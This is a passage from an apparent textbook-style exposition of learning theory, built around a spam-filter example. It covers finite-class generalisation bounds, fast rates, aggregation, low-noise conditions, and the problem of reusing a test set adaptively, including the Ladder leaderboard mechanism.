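All this takes labelled emails away from training. Cross-validation avoids the loss by splitting the data into k parts, training on all but one, measuring the error on the part left out, and averaging over the k choices of that part. The proof above does not cover it, because each email helps to train some models and to judge others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example where it fails. The labels are coin tosses, and the learner always predicts 1 if the number of 1s in its training data is odd, and always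 predicts 0 otherwise. Its true error is 50%. But if we leave out one example at a time, the estimated error is 0% when the whole sample has an even number of 1s and 100% when it has an odd number. They add that cross-validation often works very well in practice.

Experiments by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, help show how pessimistic the bound is for an ordinary comparison. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained one architecture with 30 randomly drawn configurations and picked the best model on a scoring set. They also picked the best model on a second set of the same size, then compared the two models' accuracies on the scoring set. The difference estimates how much luck raised the first model's score.

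| Benchmark | Examples in the scoring set | Average inflation, by architecture (points) | Allowance for 30 models, δ = 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.8 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | about 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 8.3 |

The comparison is a little unfair because the bound has to cover the largest of 30 gaps on 95% of samples, not the winner's average gap. The bound also has to hold for error rates near 50%, where measured errors vary most. The CIFAR-10 models had errors of 5% to 8%, and at 5% the standard deviation on 11,040 images is only 0.2 points. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same model had the lowest error on both sets, so there was no inflation.

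### Gap, excess risk and the best error in H

"How well did the model generalise?" can refer to the generalisation gap, the excess risk or the true error. The true error is the excess risk plus the approximation error, which is Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's term for the lowest true error in H. The examples below use rounded percentages, with the gap and the excess risk in percentage points.

| Case | Measured error | True error | Gap | Best error in H | Excess risk |
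|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random labellers, chosen on ten emails | 4 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 equally poor filters, chosen on a very large sample | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Old filter kept out of habit, though H contains a much better one | 30 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The random labeller has a large gap and no excess risk, because nothing in H is better than a coin toss. The old filter has no gap, and the provider knows its error rate accurately, but the filter is still a bad choice. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses "generalises" for a rule whose gap shrinks to zero and "consistent" for one whose excess risk does, and warns that other authors sometimes combine the two.

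Unlike the old filter, ERM cannot have a small gap and a large excess risk. Its measured error is at most that of h*, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to h* directly, so by Zhang's decomposition its excess risk is at most its gap plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The square-root term is 1.7 percentage points for 5,000 emails and δ = 0.05.

A large gap does less harm when the aim is only to choose. If every model looks three points better than it is, the ranking is still correct. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore argue that people who tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, should worry less about the gap than about having passed over a better configuration. They reanalysed tuning runs from seven published studies and compared each final choice with the configurations that had led earlier in the same run. Among runs where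 at least one leader improved on the starting configuration by more than 0.001 on the test metric, about 60% had no earlier leader that was better than the final choice. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the starting configuration. The 2ε guarantee permits this whenever the starting configuration is within 2ε of the best.

The approximation error can be large even in a rich class. For example, two users may label the same newsletter differently, and then no filter can be right for both. Some authors subtract this unavoidable error and call only the remainder the approximation error.

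The provider can observe neither the approximation error nor the excess risk, but a high measured error is evidence that every filter in the class has a high true error. The best filter's measured error is at least as high as ERM's, and on 10,000 emails it exceeds its own true error by at most 1.2 points with 95% probability. So if the lowest measured error in the class is 15%, the best true error is at least 13.8% at that confidence, however large H is. More emails will not help much, and the provider needs a different class. A low measured error is harder to interpret, since a rich enough class can fit any labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest then training on growing portions of the data. If the validation error starts to fall, more examples are worth collecting.

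### What a larger class gains and what it costs

Adding filters to H can lower the best true error in H and can never raise it, but it also increases 2ε, the allowance for excess risk. Suppose each filter marks an email as spam if the email contains any of up to k words chosen from a dictionary of 5,000. The second column of the table gives invented values for the best true error in each class. The columns after it add 2ε, with δ = 0.05, to give an upper bound on ERM's true error.

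| Words allowed | Best error in H | Guarantee, n = 1,000 | Guarantee, n = 10,000 | Guarantee, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | **29.6%** | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 16.3% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 31.4% | **15.4%** | 10.3% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 33.8% | 15.8% | **10.1%** |

The smallest class has the best guarantee with 1,000 emails, but the largest has the best with 100,000, even though it contains about five billion times as many filters. The provider can't use such a table to choose a class because it doesn't know the values in the second column. It can instead train one filter from each class and compare the four on a validation set, where the bound applies with |H| = 4.

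The largest possible H contains every way of labelling emails. Its best error is as low as it can be, but the sample then carries no information about emails outside it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no free lunch" theorem about this case. For any learning procedure and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which some rule makes no errors, yet the procedure has at least a one in seven chance of an error of 12.5% or more. To avoid this, a procedure has to rule out some hypotheses, or some distributions, in advance.

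### A small gap without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is sufficient for a small gap, but not necessary. If the provider ignores its sample and picks at random from the 10⁴⁴² filters that each label 100 emails correctly, H is as large as before, because any of them could be chosen. But the choice doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis applies. In fact, on about 99% of samples the chosen filter's measured and true errors differ by a hundredth of a percentage point. On each of those samples, some other filter in H has a gap of 99.99 points.

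A procedure that uses its data can also succeed without uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first describe a trivial case, which they credit to Vapnik. If one hypothesis in a class has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example, ERM always picks it, whatever else the class contains.

They also construct a case without such a shortcut. The hypotheses are points in a ball with infinitely many dimensions. Each example reveals a random half of the coordinates, and the loss is the point's distance from the centre, measured on those coordinates alone. Any finite sample leaves some coordinate unrevealed. The point one unit out along that coordinate has a measured loss of zero and a true loss of 1/2, so ERM can fail at any sample size. Adding a small multiple of the squared distance from the centre, over all coordinates, to the loss makes ERM work. Uniform convergence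 still fails, because that point's true and measured losses still differ by 1/2. ERM works because it is now stable, meaning that exchanging one of the n examples changes the chosen hypothesis's loss on any example by at most a constant divided by n.

In binary classification, a class is learnable with a guarantee that covers every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. This condition applies to the class across all distributions. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) argues that a particular algorithm on a particular distribution can still have a small generalisation gap for some other reason.

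## When the square root is unavoidable and when it is not

The allowance in the finite-class bound shrinks like 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples. For a filter that makes no errors on the sample, ten times as many are enough.

### No errors on the sample

Suppose that a filter's true error is above ε. It labels a fresh email correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all n emails in the sample correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−nε). H contains at most |H| such filters, and the union bound gives

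P(some h in H with R(h) > ε makes no errors on the sample) ≤ |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H|e^(−nε).

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H without errors on the sample satisfies

R(h) ≤ ln(|H|/δ) / n.

Blumer and his co-authors published this bound, with the same short proof, in *Occam's razor* (1987). With 1,000 filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the one-sided square-root bound. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven et al., 2015) traces the two rates to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who called the case with a perfect rule "optimistic" and the case without one "pessimistic".

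The derivation doesn't need the realisable assumption, which is that some filter in H has a true error of zero. That assumption only guarantees that ERM will find a filter with no errors on the sample. If every filter makes at least one error on the sample, the bound is still true but applies to none of them.

Suppose the provider records 20 yes-or-no features of each email, such as whether it contains a link and whether the sender is in the user's address book. A conjunction marks an email as spam if certain features are present and certain others are absent. Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions, and ln |H| is about 22. If some conjunction classifies every email correctly, the bound requires (22 + 3)/0.05, or about 500, emails for a true error of at most 5% with δ = 0.05. Without that assumption, the provider needs about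 5,100 emails to get every conjunction's measured error within five percentage points of its true error. With a tolerance of one percentage point instead of five, the two requirements rise to about 2,500 and 128,000 emails.

The difference arises because rare events have low variance. On n emails, the measured error of a filter with true error p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks to zero with p. Take 500 emails and two filters that both look five points better than they are. The first has a true error of 5% and makes no errors on the sample. We would expect 25 errors with a standard deviation of about five, so zero errors is about five standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of about 7 in a trillion. The second has a true error of 50% and a measured error of 45%. We would expect 250 errors with a standard deviation of about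 11, and 225 or fewer occur on about 1.4% of samples. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the second filter, and its proof does so by replacing the variance q(1 − q) with its largest value, 1/4.

### Between the two rates

Bernstein's inequality keeps the variance in the formula. For a filter with true error p, the probability that the measured error is too low by ε or more is at most

exp( −nε² / (2p(1 − p) + 2ε/3) ),

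and the same holds for a measured error that is too high. At p = 1/2 and small ε, the exponent is close to Hoeffding's −2nε². If p is about as small as ε, the denominator is proportional to ε, and the exponent is proportional to nε, as in the case without errors.

The provider doesn't know p, so it needs a bound in terms of the measured error. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives one for a single classifier. Dividing δ among the hypotheses extends it to a class. Writing L for ln(|H|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

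R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2R̂(h)L ) + 2L.

For a loss of 0 or 1, the number of errors that a fixed filter makes on n emails has a binomial distribution, so we don't need an approximation. If the filter made k errors, the upper limit on its true error is the largest error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ/|H|. The table compares the three methods for 1,000 filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05. All allowances are in percentage points and cover only filters whose observed error is below their true error.

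| Measured error | Square-root formula | Variance-sensitive formula | Exact binomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The variance-sensitive formula is worse than the square root for high error rates, because its derivation drops the factor 1 − p. Langford also gives a form that is never worse than the square root. It bounds the relative entropy between the measured error q and the true error p,

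q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ L whenever q < p.

The left-hand side is at least 2(p − q)², which gives the square-root bound again. When q = 0, it equals −ln(1 − p), which is at least p, so we get the bound for filters without errors. This form also holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1, where the binomial calculation doesn't apply.

Langford's example is a weather forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At δ = 0.1, the two-sided square-root formula gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.50 for its true error, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. If the forecaster is instead one of ten equally weighted candidates scored on the same 100 days, the formula gives 0.22 to 0.54 and the exact calculation gives 0.26 to 0.51. The exact intervals are only modestly narrower because the observed error rate of 0.38 is not far from 0.5. For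 a single forecaster with no errors in 100 days, the upper limit would be 0.12 by the formula and 0.03 by the exact calculation.

Many people instead estimate the variance from the sample and use an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the observed error rate. Langford objects that this interval has zero width when a classifier makes no test errors, which would mean that 100 correct answers are enough to prove it never errs. The 2L term in the variance-sensitive formula keeps the width above zero.

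The same variance argument improves the guarantee for ERM. If the best filter has true error R(h*), the excess risk is at most of order √(R(h*)L) + L. This gives the fast rate when R(h*) = 0 and the slow rate when R(h*) is a fixed constant. For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, proved that a suitable procedure attains the corresponding rate at every value of the best risk. Lower bounds going back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi show that no procedure can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

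### Where no better bound exists

For some classes, the square-root bound is nearly exact. Consider filters that label emails at random, independently of each other. Each measured error is roughly normal around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The largest of N independent normal deviations is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations when N is large, which here makes

√(2 ln |H|) / (2√n) = √( ln |H| / (2n) ).

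This is the finite-class bound without the terms for δ and for the second direction. With 1,000 such filters and 10,000 emails, the largest gap exceeds 2.0 percentage points in 5% of samples, and the full bound is 2.3.

Cohen and Kontorovich note in *Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (2022) that for d independent fair coins, the expected largest deviation among the d averages is of order √(log d/n). They add that no other way of estimating the d error rates from the sample achieves a smaller order in the worst case, so the provider can't avoid the square root by replacing the measured error with a different estimate.

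A long list of accurate filters is much less of a problem. Suppose H is an infinite list of filters that err independently, with true error rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The finite-class bound is useless because |H| is infinite, but the expected largest gap still goes to zero as the sample grows (*Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, 2023). Cohen and Kontorovich explain this by sorting the filters from the highest error rate to the lowest. For large samples, the largest value of p ln(j + 1), where p is the error rate of the j-th filter, then replaces ln |H|. If instead infinitely many of the filters were coin tosses, some filter would always have a perfect record on the sample, and the largest gap would be 50 percentage points at every sample size.

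Langford proves that we cannot improve the exact binomial version by much either, even when the hypotheses get unequal shares of δ. The proof constructs a learning problem in which the bound fails with probability close to δ. Each email's label is a fair coin toss, and the email has one feature for each classifier, which the classifier copies as its prediction. Each feature independently disagrees with the label, with a probability equal to the upper limit that the bound gives for some chosen number of errors. The bound then fails for each classifier with a probability equal to that classifier's share of δ. Because these failures are independent, at least one occurs with a probability of at least δ − δ². For δ = 0.05, that is 4.75%, compared with the 5% that the bound allows. Any substantial improvement therefore has to use information beyond the sample size, the number of errors and the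 shares of δ, such as the similarity between classifiers.

These results are about the gap, but the excess risk can also shrink as slowly as √(log |H|/n), even though choosing a filter requires only a comparison. Suppose that all mail comes from ten equally common senders, and that H contains the 1,024 filters that give each sender's mail a fixed label. Each sender's probability of spam is either 51.6% or 48.4%, with equal chances, and the provider does not know which. A sample of 10,000 emails contains about 1,000 per sender, so the observed share of spam in a sender's mail has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The majority label is wrong for about 16% of senders and adds 3.2 points to the error rate on their mail, so the average excess risk is 0.5 points. No procedure does better on average, because the majority label is the best guess available. With k senders, and spam probabilities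 one standard deviation either side of 50%, the average excess risk is about 0.16√(k/n), where k = log₂ |H|.

Lecué uses distributions of this type in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* to prove that √(log M/n) is the best possible rate for M classifiers under the 0-or-1 loss, even for procedures that may return something outside the class. ERM attains this rate, so for classification without further assumptions we can improve only the constant.

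### Choosing one predictor or combining several

With some other losses, averaging the models can avoid the square root. Suppose the 1,000 models give a probability of spam instead of a label, and the loss is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine mail. A selector is a procedure that must return one of the M models. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008) prove in *Learning by mirror averaging* that no selector can guarantee an expected excess risk below a constant times √(log M/n) under squared loss. A procedure that may return a weighted average of the models can reduce the expected excess risk to the order of (log M)/n.

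An identity for the squared loss explains why averaging helps. For any two predictors f and g,

R((f + g)/2) = (R(f) + R(g))/2 − ‖f − g‖²/4,

where ‖f − g‖² is the average squared difference between their predictions. Suppose that two models look about equally good on the sample. If their predictions are close together, the difference between their losses varies little from email to email, and a modest sample shows which is better. If their predictions are far apart, the sample may not settle the question, but their average is then clearly better than the mean of their risks. A selector gets no benefit from the second case.

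Gaïffas and Lecué (2018), in *Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation*, construct an explicit example in which ERM does badly. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and the j-th predictor returns 1 if the j-th digit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The true function is close to zero everywhere but slightly higher when the M-th digit is 1, which makes the M-th predictor better than the others by a margin of order √(log M/n). ERM has to pick it out from M nearly equal predictors using noisy data, and it fails with at least some fixed probability. In simulations with 5,000 repetitions, its excess risk followed √(log M/n). But the average of any two predictors returns zero half the time, so its squared error is about 1/2 lower than that of a single predictor.

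The procedure of Juditsky and colleagues gives each of the M models a starting weight of 1/M. After each example, it multiplies each model's weight by e^(−loss/β), where β is a fixed positive number, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights just before each example define a mixture of the models, and the final predictor is the average of these n mixtures.

The guarantee has a short proof. For predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, and β = 2, e^(−loss/β) is a concave function of the prediction. A mixture's loss on an example is therefore at most −β times the logarithm of the weighted average of the models' values of e^(−loss/β). This weighted average is the factor by which the total weight would shrink on that example if we did not rescale. Adding up over all n examples, the mixtures' total loss is at most −β ln W, where W is the total weight left at the end without rescaling.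 The best model alone contributes e^(−T/β)/M to W, where T is its own total loss, so the mixtures' total loss is at most T + β ln M. Dividing by n and taking expectations gives

E[R(final predictor)] ≤ R(best model) + β ln M / n.

The last step holds because each mixture is independent of the example on which we evaluate it, and because under a convex loss the risk of an average of several predictors is at most the average of their risks.

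With 1,000 models and 10,000 emails, the expected excess risk is at most 0.0014, while the corresponding bound for ERM is 0.019. The bound on the total excess loss from searching over M models is β ln M regardless of n, so the bound per example falls as 1/n.

This procedure gives every model some weight. Gaïffas and Lecué show that two models are enough. They split the sample in half, use the first half to find the model with the lowest error, and discard models whose error is clearly higher. On the second half, they try every mixture of that lowest-error model with one surviving model and keep the best. With high probability, the resulting mixture also has an excess risk of order (log M)/n. Since a single model can't guarantee that rate, two is the minimum. They credit Tsybakov with proving in 2003 that (log M)/n is the best possible rate in regression with normally distributed noise.

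Lecué examines a family of losses, from the 0-or-1 loss through the hinge loss to curved losses like the squared one, and finds where the optimal rate changes. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is a straight line over the relevant range. Up to and including the hinge loss, the optimal rate is √(log M/n) and ERM attains it. Beyond that, with any curvature, the optimal rate is (log M)/n and selectors do not attain it. Lecué notes the awkward consequence that, apart from the hinge loss, ERM is optimal only for non-convex losses, whose empirical risk is hard to minimise in practice.

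### Labels with little noise

The ten-sender example depended on labels that were nearly coin tosses. If most emails are clearly spam or clearly genuine, ERM can beat the square root under the 0-or-1 loss too. The Bayes rule f* is the rule that gives every email its more probable label, and no rule has a lower true error. Lecué (2007), in *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption*, works with a condition introduced by Mammen and Tsybakov, the margin or low-noise condition. It requires that, for some constants c and κ ≥ 1, every rule f satisfies

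P(f and f* disagree) ≤ c (R(f) − R(f*))^(1/κ).

A rule that is nearly as good as the Bayes rule must then label nearly all emails the same way the Bayes rule does. When κ = 1, every email's probability of being spam differs from 50% by at least a fixed amount. As κ grows, the condition allows more emails with probabilities near 50%, and in the limit it excludes nothing.

Bernstein's inequality turns this condition into a rate. A filter and the Bayes rule have different losses only on emails where they disagree. If the filter's risk is r above that of the Bayes rule, the variance of the difference in loss is at most c r^(1/κ). The filter is then unlikely to match the Bayes rule on the sample once nr²/r^(1/κ) is well above ln |H|, which happens when r is well above

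(ln |H| / n)^(κ/(2κ − 1)).

For κ = 1 the exponent is 1, for κ = 2 it is 2/3, and as κ grows it approaches 1/2. With 1,000 filters and 10,000 emails, these rates come to 0.07, 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points, before any constants. ERM attains them without taking κ as an input.

The constant in Lecué's theorem is at least 34,000, so the theorem describes how the excess risk shrinks as n grows but gives no useful figure for a sample of 10,000. These rates also require a filter in H that is almost as good as the Bayes rule. If the best filter is worse by a fixed amount, the guarantee has an extra term of order √(log M/n), which Lecué proves no procedure can avoid in general. This probably applies to a provider with 1,000 keyword rules, since users can recognise spam in ways that no keyword rule captures.

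We can avoid the second catch by comparing each filter with the best one in H instead of the Bayes rule. van Erven and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind with small constants. For the 0-or-1 loss, their condition is about the emails on which h* and another filter disagree. If h* is right on at least three quarters of these emails, whichever other filter we compare it with, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of ERM is at most

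5 ln(|H|/δ) / n.

For 1,000 filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 from the general guarantee, and it holds even if h* has a high error rate. But the advantage disappears if h* is right only slightly more than half the time when it disagrees with another filter. If h* is right in 52.5% of disagreements instead of 75%, the factor of 5 becomes 50 and the bound rises to 5.0 points.

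### One distribution at a time

All the lower bounds above let the distribution depend on the sample size. In the ten-sender example, the spam probabilities were one standard deviation away from 50%, so they had to move closer to 50% as the sample grew. A real mail provider faces one distribution, and collecting more emails doesn't change it.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, study how fast the excess risk falls as n grows and the distribution stays fixed. For every finite class and every distribution, the expected excess risk of ERM falls exponentially in n. The rate depends on the distribution, so the provider can't calculate it in advance.

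Two hypotheses are enough to prove the idea. Let the risk of h₂ be γ above the risk of h₁. For each example, subtract the loss of h₂ from the loss of h₁. The result lies between −1 and 1 and has expectation −γ. ERM can choose h₂ only if the average of these differences over the sample is zero or more, which means that it is at least γ above its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality for a range of 2 gives this a probability of at most exp(−nγ²/2). The wrong choice costs γ, so

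E[excess risk] ≤ γ exp(−nγ²/2).

For a larger class, let γ be the difference between the lowest risk and the next lowest. Hanneke and Moran use the union bound to show that ERM picks a suboptimal hypothesis with probability at most 2|H| exp(−nγ²/2).

The table gives the two-hypothesis limit in percentage points, with the largest value for each sample size in bold.

| Difference in risk γ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
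|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | **6.1** | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 point | 1.0 | **0.61** | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1 points | 0.1 | 0.10 | **0.061** |

The values in each row eventually fall exponentially, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover the bold values, which fall by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in the sample. For a given n, the most harmful difference is γ = 1/√n, because a much larger difference is easy to detect and a wrong choice adds little error when the difference is much smaller. At γ = 1/√n the limit is 0.61/√n, so the square root in the worst-case rate comes from choosing a new, harder distribution for each sample size.

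No procedure can achieve a faster than exponential rate for every distribution. Suppose two filters disagree about one type of email, all mail is of this type, and two thirds of it is spam. With probability 3⁻ⁿ, every email in the sample is genuine, and a provider that trusts its data will choose the wrong filter. Hanneke and Moran call the result for finite classes "rather obvious". The harder part of their work is about infinite classes, none of which can achieve a fully exponential rate for every distribution.

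The exponential rate may take effect only when the sample is very large. If the best two of 1,000 filters differ by 0.1 percentage points, the limit 2|H| exp(−nγ²/2) stays above 1 until the provider has about 15 million emails. With 10,000 emails, the worst-case bound is more informative. The exponential rate also applies only to the choice of filter. Even when ERM is almost certain to return the best one, the provider still has to estimate its error rate from the sample. For a filter with a true error of 5%, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95/n).

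## Why the class must be fixed before the data are seen

The proof of the finite-class bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis separately, which is valid only if that hypothesis does not depend on the sample. H must therefore be a single set, chosen independently of the sample, that contains every hypothesis the procedure could return on any possible sample, not just those the developer tried on this one.

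Suppose a developer reads 10,000 emails, notices that "voucher" often appears in the spam, and writes a single rule that looks for this word. The developer has scored only one rule, but a different sample might have suggested "casino" or "inheritance". If the developer would always have picked one word from a dictionary of 5,000, then |H| is 5,000, and the allowance at δ = 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a single rule. Reading the emails first does little harm here because the possible rules are few and can be listed in advance.

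### A class chosen after the data

The bound can fail if we choose H after seeing the data. For example, a filter could memorise every spam email in the sample, mark exact copies of them as spam, and mark everything else as genuine. Its measured error is zero, but if half of all mail is spam and no email ever recurs word for word, its true error is 50%. If we then define H as this one filter, |H| = 1 and the allowance is 1.4 points. The actual gap is 50 points on every sample, although the bound is supposed to fail on at most 5% of samples.

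Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to this filter, because its losses on the sample are zero whichever emails arrive. H must contain one memorising filter for every set of spam emails the sample could have included. If each email is 1,000 bits long, ln |H| is almost seven million, and the allowance is over 1,800 percentage points. Collecting more emails doesn't help, because ln |H| grows about as fast as n.

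### Repeated use of one test set

Reusing a test set can have a similar but less obvious effect. Suppose the provider scores a model on 10,000 labelled emails, designs another after seeing the score, scores that one on the same emails, and continues until it has tested k models. If all k models had existed before the first scoring, the largest gap would be of order √(ln k/n), as in the comparison of 20 trained models. But here each new model may depend on the earlier scores, and therefore on the test set. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out that most statistical theory assumes researchers choose their analyses before gathering the data, whereas they usually choose each analysis after seeing the results of the last.

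With adaptive choices, the gap can reach order √(k/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that achieves this. The attacker submits k filters that label every email at random and learns the measured error of each. The attacker's final filter then labels each email by majority vote among the filters with a measured error of at most 50%.

On 10,000 test emails, the number of correct labels from a random filter has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The filters above the mean get about 5,040 right on average, so each is right on a given test email with a probability of about 50.4%. A majority vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random filters, about 500 score above the mean, and their majority vote is right on about 57% of the test emails. On new emails, each filter still has a 50% chance of being right, so the true error of the majority vote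 is 50%.

The table gives gaps in percentage points for 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05.

| Random filters k | Allowance if all models are fixed in advance | Typical gap of the majority vote | Allowance if all possible votes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 18.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 58.9 |

The allowance in the second column doesn't apply to the majority vote, because the attacker chose its members by their scores. Depending on the k scores, the attacker can keep or discard the filters in 2^k ways, each giving a different vote. A class containing all these votes has ln |H| of about k ln 2, so the last column also grows as √(k/n). The attack is therefore within a constant factor of the worst that the corrected bound permits.

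Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the published score. They copied the scoring of Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions and at the time rounded published scores to five decimal places. The published error fell well below 50%, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed at 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels count towards the score.

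An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, each record has d numerical attributes, all pure noise, and the analyst wants a combination of attributes with a high average. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average on the data is positive or negative, then flips the negative ones and adds everything up with equal weights. This procedure is reasonable and adapts to the data only once, in the last step, but the combination's average on the data is about √(2d/(πn)) standard deviations, although its true average is zero. With 1,000 attributes and 10,000 records, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

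### Counting answers

We can restore the bound by counting the answers the developer might receive. Suppose the provider answers T yes-or-no questions about the test set, such as whether a model's error is below 5%. If everything else that influences the developer's choices is fixed, including the training data and any coin tosses, the first model is the same for every test set. The second model has at most two possibilities, one for each answer to the first question. The third has at most four, and a model designed after T answers has at most 2^T.

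In principle, somebody could write down all these models before drawing the test set, by working out what the developer would do after each string of answers. They form a legitimate class, even though the developer will only ever build the models along one path. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the model designed after T answers is at most

√( (T ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, state the argument in a more general form. Suppose the earlier steps of an analysis can produce at most 2^b outputs, and for each fixed output the next step goes wrong with probability at most β. Then the next step goes wrong with probability at most 2^b β when the earlier output depends on the data. "Going wrong" can mean any event, not just a large gap, and the examples need not be independent, as long as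 β is a valid bound for each fixed output.

Exact scores give a developer much more information than yes-or-no answers. The error on n emails can take n + 1 values, so Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities for the last of k models. For 20 models scored one after another on 5,000 emails, with δ = 0.05, the allowance is 2.6 points if all the models exist in advance, 4.2 points if the developer gets one yes-or-no answer after each model, and 12.9 points if the developer gets exact scores.

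### The Ladder, and answers with noise

A competition may receive thousands of submissions, so revealing even one bit for each is too much. Blum and Hardt avoid this by giving participants new information only when they make real progress. Their mechanism, the Ladder, stores the best error published so far. If a new submission beats this by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old value again.

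The error lies between 0 and 1, so the published value can fall at most about 1/η times. To describe everything a participant has seen, we only need to record each time it fell and its new value, which takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits for k submissions. By the counting argument, the gap is then of order √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), and the rounding and the threshold add an error of about η. A smaller step η makes the published values more precise but reveals more information. Setting the two terms equal gives the best compromise, with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

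This shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, but k appears only in the logarithm. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 emails, the argument gives an allowance of about 16 percentage points with η = 0.05, compared with 68 for exact scores. The guarantee covers only the best error so far, not the error of every submission. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can do better than order √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance.

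For practical use, they propose a version that sets the step from the data, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds its estimated standard error. In their experiment with random submissions, this version showed little bias, because each new record makes the next one less likely and only about log k records occur. They also reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions under this rule, and the top ten places hardly changed. The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts each participant has.

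The provider can also add noise to every score. In the attack above, the measured error of a random filter typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, the attacker can barely tell which filters were above average and needs about 17 times as many filters to get the same effect. The same noise hardly affects a developer comparing models that differ by ten points.

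The theory behind this comes from differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one example change the probability of each possible answer by at most a small factor. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2014 that a model built from such answers cannot fit the sample much better than it fits new data. With exact averages, the sample size must grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions k. With independent noise added, it must grow only as roughly √k. A much slower algorithm needs a sample size that grows only as a power of log k, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can answer many more than n² questions. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) sharpened these bounds.

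Thresholdout, the method in the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, uses noise and limits what the developer learns about the holdout set. The developer works freely on a training set, and the algorithm compares each result with the result on the holdout set. If the two agree, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the algorithm returns the holdout result with noise added. It can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the developer overfits at most about n² times.

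### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Researchers rarely use these mechanisms. For years they have scored models on the same public test sets and seen the exact results. The worst-case bound for this practice is useless once the number of models exceeds the number of test examples.

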